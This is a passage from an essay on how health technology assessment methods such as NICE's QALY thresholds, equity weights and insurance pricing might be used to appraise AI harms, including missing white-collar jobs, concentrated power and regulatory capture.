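Diffuse harm is easier to overlook than a catastrophe because it is small or uncertain for each person, spread over many people and hard to trace to a cause. Suppose 40 million people use an AI companion that raises their chance of becoming depressed in a given year from 5% to 5.05%, causing 20,000 extra cases a year. A randomised trial would need about 3 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The people harmed couldn't tell that the companion was the cause, because 2 million other users would have become depressed without it.

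Decision-makers' accounts also tend to leave out diffuse harm. A hospital that buys an AI copilot to draft doctors' notes might hire fewer secretaries and count the wages it avoids paying as a saving. The people it would have hired are neither its patients nor its staff, so their loss doesn't appear in its budget, and NICE's reference case would leave it out too. Hill and colleagues want HTA to consider the system-wide effects of frontier AI, such as changes to staff roles and whole services, but they are concerned with health care rather than the job market.

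### The missing white-collar jobs

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would predict, according to findings reported in November 2026 by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), which describes the findings, puts the number of such jobs at about 31.9 million instead of the predicted 33.4 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

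RAISE US has a reason to emphasise threats to jobs, since its purpose is to help with them. But its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*), and they might prefer other explanations.

A graduate who gets no reply to an application can't tell whether the employer is using AI, saving money or hiring someone better. Rising unemployment, the usual warning sign, is also missing. Wolfers (2026), in *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?*, reports that American unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, the same as at the start of 2025, even though the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month.

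Before attributing any of the missing jobs to AI, an appraiser would need a comparator, here employment in a United States without generative AI. The 1.5 million figure comes from assuming that white-collar employment would have kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. If growth would have been about two-thirds of a percentage point a year slower since then even without AI, there would be no shortfall. Some slowdown is likely, because the American labour force has been shrinking since January 2025 as older workers retire and immigration falls. However, a smaller labour force wouldn't by itself explain why white-collar jobs declined while other jobs increased.

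The appraiser would then have to separate the effect of AI from other causes. The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used unemployment benefit claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in each occupation. In occupations where AI could do many of the tasks, the risk began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out that November, and then levelled off. Once Frank and colleagues allowed for interest rates, they found no significant extra effect of AI exposure after ChatGPT's launch.

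Benefit claims miss many people who never got a job, since new graduates often can't claim, so Frank and colleagues also examined millions of LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards were less likely than earlier ones to enter these occupations, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT was released.

Payroll records provide more support for blaming AI. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed group and grew by about 10% in the other, leaving the more exposed group 19% behind, up from 15% a year earlier. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. But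 the gap among young workers shrinks when the researchers account for education, and they don't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

Young workers in similar jobs also fell behind around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, as Meng and Chen (2026) note in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*. AI has probably contributed to the recent decline among young workers, but none of this evidence shows what share of the 1.5 million missing jobs is due to AI.

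Studies that find no clear effect on employment don't settle the matter either, because the effect could still be large. Workers report that generative AI saves them 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours. Meng and Chen tested two comparisons of employment and found that neither could rule out that employers had turned all the saved time into job cuts.

As a rough check, if white-collar workers saved the same 2.2% of their hours and employers needed proportionally fewer people, about 730,000 jobs would disappear, roughly half the 1.5 million shortfall. The loss could be larger, because white-collar workers may save more time than average and some employers may delay hiring, expecting AI to improve.

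A regulator deciding whether to release one new model would also have to allow for rival models that employers could use instead. The next table combines these unknowns, with invented values at the low and high ends:

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Missing jobs, after correcting the trend | 500,000 | 1.5 million |
| Share due to AI | 10% | 75% |
| Share of AI's effect that depends on this model | 2% | 20% |
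| Yearly loss per job, after allowing for other work people find | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Harm to charge to the release each year | $10 million | $9 billion |

The highest result is 900 times the lowest. Better data could narrow the range, and Meng and Chen suggest measuring how many hours people in each occupation spend using AI. The appraiser would also have to count the gains, because the wages an employer saves go to its owners, remaining staff or customers. Society as a whole could therefore gain even while many young people lose.

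### A harm without a unit

Unlike jobs, concentrated power has no unit of measurement. Suppose that in ten years most banks, newspapers and government departments rely on one company's AI, which each bought because it was the best and cheapest. Nobody has lost money or become ill. But the company could cut off a critic or influence what officials read, and few of its customers could do without it.

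Much of this harm lies in what the company could do, so it might never produce an incident to count. An appraiser could measure the company's market share, or how many months a customer would need to switch suppliers, but there is no agreed way to convert either figure into a loss of freedom. People also disagree about whether concentration is always bad, since a government may find it easier to enforce safety rules on three developers than on 300.

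One response is to rank harms without putting numbers on them. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) ranks the harms in reported AI incidents by severity, then measures how unevenly each type of harm is distributed across the severity levels. It finds that political and physical harms are the most concentrated and treats them as the most urgent. But this method could miss a gradual shift of power, which may never enter an incident database.

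A regulator could instead set a condition, for example that every government department must be able to change its AI supplier within six months. Appraisers could then look for the cheapest way to meet it, leaving lawmakers to decide how much dependence on one company is acceptable.

### Who gets the benefit

Even when a harm has a unit of measurement, the total doesn't show who gains and who loses. NICE's rule is that a QALY counts the same whoever receives it, but it makes several exceptions, including one for severe illness. In 2022 it introduced weights of 1.2 and 1.7 for conditions that take away a large part of the health people would otherwise have had. At the higher weight, a gain of 0.5 QALY counts as 0.85. If a drug that produces this gain costs an extra £15,000, its cost per QALY falls from £30,000 to about £17,600.

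For ultra-rare diseases, NICE uses a threshold of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, up to ten times its basic threshold. Its justification is that developing drugs and collecting evidence are difficult when there are very few patients, so the higher threshold is partly an incentive for companies. If displaced care produces a QALY for £12,936, spending £300,000 to gain one QALY means other patients lose about 23. A funder of AI safety would face a similar choice over languages with few speakers. Testing a chatbot's safeguards in Icelandic may cost as much as in Spanish but protects far fewer people.

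NICE can also take health inequalities into account, as it did for exagamglogene autotemcel, a one-off gene therapy for severe sickle cell disease. In Britain, the disease mainly affects people of African or Caribbean family background. NICE's *Equality impact assessment for the single technology appraisal of exagamglogene autotemcel* records that the committee considered race and deprivation, and accepted a higher cost-effectiveness ratio than its usual maximum.

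Even after that adjustment for inequalities, some of the most likely cost-effectiveness ratios were too high, so the committee refused routine funding, according to NICE's *Final draft guidance consultation* (2025). NICE's *Exagamglogene autotemcel for treating severe sickle cell disease* (2025) lists uncertainties that include how long the effect lasts and how often complications occur. The committee instead recommended the therapy under managed access, reversing its draft decision of March 2024, as European Pharmaceutical Review's *NICE recommends gene therapy for severe sickle cell disease* reports. Concern for fairness raised the price the committee would accept, but patients got the treatment only because NICE could also postpone the final decision.

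### Following the gains and losses

In May 2025, NICE added a more systematic method to its manual, called distributional cost-effectiveness analysis. It divides the population into groups, estimates how much health each group gains from a treatment, and subtracts the health each group loses when the NHS takes money from other care. In its *Support document*, NICE prefers to group people by how deprived their neighbourhoods are. It assumes that displaced care is spread equally across the groups, but also asks for other scenarios.

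The table shows why those scenarios matter, using an invented treatment that gains 900 QALYs and displaces 900. In the first net result, each fifth of the population loses 180 QALYs. In the second, poorer groups lose more, from 260 in the most deprived fifth down to 100 in the least deprived.

| Fifth of the population | QALYs gained | Net change if losses are equal | Net change if poorer groups lose more |
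|---|---|---|---|
| Most deprived | 300 | +120 | +40 |
| Second | 220 | +40 | 0 |
| Third | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 120 | −60 | −20 |
| Least deprived | 80 | −100 | −20 |

An ordinary analysis would find that the treatment breaks even. The distributional analysis shows that it shifts 160 QALYs towards poorer groups if losses fall equally across groups, but only 40 if they do not. A treatment may therefore reduce inequality much less than it appears to, depending on whose care is cut to fund it. An appraiser could examine an AI safety budget in the same way, by asking whose protection a funder would cut to pay for a new measure.

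A committee must still decide how much a fairer distribution is worth. Suppose two AI safety measures cost the same. Measure A prevents 100 units of harm among the best-off fifth of the population, and measure B prevents 90 units among the worst-off fifth.

| Weight on harm to the worst-off | Value of A | Value of B | Better measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | A |
| 1.11 | 100 | about 100 | Neither |
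| 1.5 | 100 | 135 | B |
| 2 | 100 | 180 | B |

B is the better choice if harm to the worst-off is given more than about 1.11 times (100 ÷ 90) the weight of other harm. Committee members don't have to agree on an exact weight, because one who favours 1.3 and another who favours 3 would both choose B. But the break-even weight depends on the estimate of how much harm B prevents. If B prevented only 60 units, the weight would have to be above 1.67.

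### When users gain and others bear the risk

Unlike most medicines, many AI systems put people other than their users at risk. Suppose a voice-cloning service is worth $20 a year to each of 10 million users, or $200 million in total. Criminals use it to defraud 5,000 people, who lose $30,000 each, or $150 million in total. The service passes an ordinary cost-benefit test by $50 million, although the victims may never have used it. It would fail if each dollar of harm to victims counted more than about 1.33 times as much as a dollar of benefit to users.

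The company could compensate the victims in full and still leave its users better off overall, but only if the victims can show which service the criminals used. When nobody can trace the harm, the victims go uncompensated even if users gain more than the victims lose, and reducing the harm in advance may be the only practical way to protect them.

The job losses could also be unequal, though researchers disagree about who is losing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the effect mainly in young people's employment, with little change in base pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, finds no detectable effect on employment but slower wage growth in the most exposed occupations. The slowdown was greatest among the lowest earners and not significant among the highest. A programme to help young graduates would miss many of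 the workers affected in the second study.

The value of a statistical life can produce a much larger inequality between countries, because poorer people can pay less for safety. Suppose an appraiser uses $10 million per life in the United States and scales the figure in proportion to income. In a country with a twentieth of the income, the appraiser would value a life at $500,000. A safeguard that prevents 100 deaths there would be valued at $50 million, half as much as one that prevents 10 deaths in the United States. If every life counted for $10 million, the safeguard in the poorer country would be valued at $1 billion.

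Using the lower figure is reasonable when a poorer country's government is spending its own citizens' money, because those citizens may prefer clean water to a costly safeguard against a small risk from AI. This doesn't apply when a developer in a rich country creates the risk and would pay for the safeguard. The victims' low income then doesn't limit what the developer can afford or how much the victims lose by dying. A regulator of an AI system used worldwide should therefore probably use one value for all the lives at risk.

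Any such weight is a political choice, and critics can reasonably object to leaving it to economists. Once weights are open to negotiation, every group has a reason to argue for a higher weight for its own members. Equal weights are simpler and harder to manipulate, but they are also a political choice, because they count a unit of harm to the best-off as much as a unit to the worst-off. When harm is measured in money, leaving out the weights doesn't even treat people equally, because richer people can pay more to avoid the same harm.

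NICE tells analysts not to weight QALYs for inequality but lets committees use their judgement about it. Each decision still implies a weight. If a committee whose usual limit is £35,000 per QALY accepts £40,000 for a disadvantaged group, it has valued that group's health about 1.14 times as highly as other people's. According to its *Health inequalities modular update* (2026), NICE is monitoring how often companies submit evidence on inequality and how committees use it.

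## Who would run the appraisal and act on it

When a NICE committee accepts a higher price to reduce inequality, the NHS pays that price. An AI committee could use the same methods and have no effect, because developers don't normally need a favourable appraisal before they release a model or leave out a safeguard.

### Why companies take NICE seriously

Before NICE existed, regional committees judged which medicines were good value, and a patient's chance of getting an expensive drug depended on where they lived. The government set up NICE in 1999 and, from July 2003, legally required local NHS bodies to fund the treatments NICE recommended (Abraham and Balendran, 2025, *The Political Sociology of NICE*).

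Abraham and Balendran counted 485 NICE drug appraisals up to March 2015, of which 84% ended in approval, but the possibility of refusal still affects the price. Suppose 10,000 patients a year need a drug that costs £1,000 per patient to make. At a price of £15,000, the company earns £140 million a year from the NHS. If it cuts the price to £12,500, it earns £115 million, and if NICE refuses the drug, it earns almost nothing. The company will therefore accept the cut, and for the same reason it will hand over its trial data and let outsiders rerun its economic model.

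The people who lose from a decision also need a way to challenge it. Jonathan Benger, NICE's chief executive, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in June 2026 that NICE answers every response to its consultations (*Innovation in the NHS*, 2026). Patient groups sometimes use the formal appeal, which he called a last resort. He accepted that a refusal "feels very unfair" to a patient who misses out, but argued it is fair to the population as a whole.

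Published reasons matter because committees don't decide by arithmetic alone. Abraham and Balendran cite Brown and Calnan's research on NICE's appraisal of four Alzheimer's drugs, which found that such decisions involve scientific uncertainty as well as social and ethical judgements. Benger explained that people with direct experience of a disease can tell a committee about benefits missing from the research, which the committee can then allow for. A committee appraising AI safety measures would have to rely on judgement even more. If it put the chance of a disaster at 1%, neither the developer nor the people at risk could contest that figure unless the committee published it and explained where it came from.

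### When the company supplies the evidence

In Japan, drug companies and a public research centre analyse the same products, so their conclusions can be compared. Hirano, Yuasa and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Differences Between Manufacturers and Public Analyses in Health Technology Assessment*, examined 31 products covering 74 groups of patients. The companies rated the product as good value for 53 groups, and the public analysts for only 32. The differences in cost-effectiveness often came from assumptions about quality of life and the patients' condition at the start.

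The comparison doesn't show which side was right. The research team included staff from Pfizer and IQVIA, a company that does research for the drug industry. The team suggests that clearer official guidance would help, but disagreements over the benefit or how to measure it rose from 41% of patient groups to 65% after Japan revised its guidelines in 2022.

Published research shows a similar pattern. *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis* discusses a study in the medical journal *BMJ* of 8,192 cost-effectiveness analyses. Of the industry-sponsored analyses, 78.7% reported a cost below $50,000 per QALY, compared with 65.4% of the others. Companies may mainly sponsor studies of their best products, so bias need not explain the whole gap. *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* includes four cases in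 which the upper end of the official estimate for a cancer drug was more than $500,000 per QALY above the company's figure.

NICE has given up some independent analysis to work faster. *Inside the ‘Black Box’ of Pharmaceuticalisation* describes a change after 2008, following criticism of the old process by some companies, patient groups and politicians. Academic groups had previously had time to develop their own analyses of a drug's cost-effectiveness, but in the faster process they mainly reviewed the company's analysis.

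An appraiser of AI safety measures would face more of this pressure, because developers release new models every few months and hold most of the evidence on how people use them. Besides the developer's report, the appraiser would need access to the model, to run tests the developer hadn't chosen, and a sample of usage records. A developer would have little reason to provide either if it lost nothing by refusing.

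### A market without an NHS

Millions of people and companies buy AI, and none of them can refuse a product on behalf of a whole country, as the NHS can. Many of the people at risk from AI aren't customers. A bank choosing an AI agent has good reason to care whether the agent deletes files, but much less reason to pay extra for a model that won't help a stranger make a weapon.

For now, developers mostly decide for themselves what counts as safe enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria, most of them based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that companies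 could have scored much higher without new research.

These weaknesses would matter to anyone trying to appraise the companies. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, the nearest thing in a safety policy to a threshold. Many said only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its policy suggests.

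These policies now have some legal force. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their policies and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in yearly sales, the maximum fine equals about half an hour's revenue. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague commitment is harder to break.

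Governments could gain some of the NHS's bargaining power by buying together. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $20 million a year, and several governments agree to buy only models that have it. If they spend $100 million a year with the developer and it keeps 30% of that as profit, refusing would cost it $30 million, so it would add the safeguard. If they spend only $50 million, refusing would cost it $15 million, and it might prefer to lose their business. Joint buying would work best for safeguards that a developer has to build into every copy of a model. Otherwise, the developer could sell governments a safer version and keep selling the old one to everyone else.

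### Regulators, institutes and outside assessors

The European Commission comes closest to having the power to refuse. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can meet their obligations under the Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office their safety policies. The Commission can use these policies as evidence.

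But these powers concern risk, and the Commission has no equivalent of a cost per QALY for judging when a safeguard costs too much. A developer also doesn't need a favourable appraisal before releasing a general-purpose model in Europe, so the Commission may have to act after people have started to depend on the model. And if a developer withdraws from Europe, criminals can still use its model elsewhere to attack European targets.

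Government institutes have technical expertise but less authority. The UK's AISI tests models and publishes its findings, but it has largely relied on developers for access. When the American government wanted to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used export controls, which took effect without anyone publicly weighing the model's benefits against its risks. An institute could check a developer's case, as NICE's external assessment group does for drugs. A regulator with legal powers would then decide, so the people who estimated the risk wouldn't also have to defend the decision politically.

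Private assessors such as Gray Swan can work faster than governments and publish comparisons that buyers understand. But they can't compel a developer to cooperate, and an assessor that depends on developers for income may hesitate to publish a harsh verdict. Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case couldn't even establish which parts of the system the case's claim covered.

American health care has a private appraisal body but no single national buyer. *Institute for Clinical and Economic Review's role in the US health care* explains that Steven Pearson founded the institute because insurers and hospitals often decided in private what to cover. The institute publicly assesses whether a drug's benefits match its price, and leaves the decision to others. Benger told the Lords that American drug prices are far higher than anywhere else, and attributed this to the lack of a government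 HTA process. The US differs from other countries in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that a published assessment has less influence when no large buyer has to act on it. An AI version would probably have even less influence, because American insurers at least pay for the drugs, while most buyers of AI don't pay for the harm it does to others.

### Insurers as price-setters

Insurance could make developers pay for some of that harm in advance, and it would also put a price on safety measures. If an insurer charges a developer $30 million a year for liability cover, but would charge $18 million with a particular safeguard in place, the safeguard is worth at least $12 million a year to the developer.

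Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers could make advanced AI safer despite moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage. Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

Without insurance, a company is likely to take too little care, partly because it can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion and a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $100 million. It would therefore reject a $300 million safeguard that removed the whole danger. The next table shows how compulsory insurance would change this if premiums equalled the insurer's expected payments and the insurer stopped charging once the safeguard was in place.

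| Compulsory cover | Yearly premium | Developer's own expected loss | Most it would pay for the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| $2 billion | $20 million | $100 million | $120 million |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $100 million | $300 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $0 | $1 billion |

Trout proposes a law that would require a few leading developers to carry cover of about $2 billion or more for specific catastrophes, such as those involving biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers couldn't meet the requirement through insurance companies they own individually, as the largest firms otherwise would. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that they might charge 6% to 10% of the sum insured for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for a typical cyber policy. They would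 probably refuse to provide cover much above $500 million.

Developers would then have to set up a mutual, an insurer they own together, or the government could force the insurance industry to share the risk. Trout prefers a mutual because it could draw on the developers' engineers and would return any surplus to its members. As the only insurer in this market, it would also have more reason to pay for safety research, since no rival could use the results to undercut it.

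In the table, a $2 billion policy barely changes what the developer would spend. Trout would reply that, beyond a certain level of liability, adding more does little to make companies more careful. If so, most of the benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and research rather than from the premium.

The best evidence for using insurers comes from nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool the industry formed after a 1957 law, inspects reactors and adjusts their premiums according to what its engineers find. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while the government-commissioned estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate had been closer.

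Insurers have done much worse with dangers they hadn't thought about. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they commonly covered terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. Life insurers coped fairly well with Covid-19 because they had modelled pandemics, but insurers that covered businesses for lost trade had not expected long lockdowns. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger once they have recognised it, even with little data. Insurers now recognise some AI dangers. But even nuclear insurers limit what they will pay, and their maximum cover has not grown much since 1957, after inflation.

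The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff raise a more direct problem with using premiums to value safeguards. Based on the record of cyber insurance, they expect insurers to struggle to tell a careful AI company from a careless one, so premiums would depend on things that are easy to check, such as a company's size and the industries it serves. Suppose a $5 million safeguard would halve a developer's risk. An insurer that could see this might cut a $30 million premium to $15 million. If the insurer priced only by size and industry, the premium would stay at $30 million and the developer would be $5 million worse off.

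Trout accepts that this is a serious difficulty but has two replies. Insurers can refuse cover to companies that lack certain protections, as cyber insurers do with those that don't use multi-factor authentication. And even a crude premium makes it more expensive to deploy risky AI widely, which could slow companies that are racing for customers. Both are good reasons to consider compulsory insurance, but neither produces a price for an individual safeguard, so somebody would still have to work out which protections were worth requiring.

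Insurance also works only where a court could hold someone liable. Trout acknowledges that it will always have trouble covering diffuse harms, such as social media's part in the decline of American newsrooms, where it is unclear whom anyone could sue. It would be just as unclear whom a graduate could sue if they never got a first job because of AI.

### Who should set the threshold

A public body that appraised AI would need a threshold, and NICE's experience shows how a government can take control of one. Until 2026, ministers had no power to direct NICE's procedures, as the Department of Health and Social Care acknowledged when it proposed giving them that power. Of the 203 people and organisations that answered the department's consultation, 76% opposed letting NICE change its methods on a minister's orders without consulting anyone. Many feared political interference. Most businesses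 that replied opposed limiting the new power to the threshold, and some respondents also wanted ministers to be able to lower the discount rate.

The UK Parliament records that the regulations took effect on 24 March 2026, and that in April a joint committee of both Houses warned that they made an "unusual or unexpected use" of the law behind them. The UK Parliament's *Health and Social Care* (2026) shows that 38 MPs signed the motion to annul them. Benger told the Lords in June that he had not seen the government's impact assessment, though NICE had supplied some information for it. He understood that the change was meant to raise spending on medicines, but could not say by how much.

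Pressure on NICE began long before this. In October 1999, it rejected the flu drug Relenza in its first decision. According to Abraham and Balendran, senior executives from three drug companies protested to the prime minister, and within a month the government and the industry had set up a joint task force that excluded patients and doctors. NICE reversed its decision a year later, officially because of new data from the manufacturer, though many NHS experts doubted that the evidence had changed. Abraham and Balendran conclude that the industry has had privileged access to policy on NICE from the start, often through ministers rather than through NICE itself.

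An AI appraisal body would be at least as exposed to pressure from industry and government as NICE is. A handful of developers have most of the expertise, and governments want their investment and worry about falling behind other countries. Long terms for the body's leaders, public funding and limits on staff moving between the body and the companies would help. But these wouldn't stop a government from changing the law, and they probably couldn't have protected NICE's threshold from a trade negotiation.

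There is also a good argument that ministers should set such values. NICE considers it right for an elected government to decide how much to spend on a tax-funded health service. Experts can't discover by studying AI how much the public should give up to prevent a death, or how much weight to give people who aren't born yet. An independent committee that chose these values would be making political decisions that voters couldn't reverse.

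The estimates of risk need more protection than the threshold. Suppose a safeguard costs $500 million and is expected to prevent 100 deaths, or $5 million per death prevented. At a threshold of $10 million, the regulator should require it. A minister who wanted to spare the developer could lower the threshold to $4 million. Or officials could persuade the analysts to cut their estimate from 100 deaths to 40, which would raise the cost to $12.5 million per death prevented. After either change, the regulator would no longer require the safeguard. Newspapers would report a lower threshold, but they could miss a lower estimate, which might come from one altered assumption among hundreds in a model.

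The British government's new power formally follows this division, since it covers the threshold and leaves NICE in charge of its other methods. For AI, the law could also require ministers to publish an impact assessment before changing the threshold, and bar them from changing it for a single case. A minister who wanted to help one developer would then have to openly lower the value placed on preventing a death, and do so for every developer.
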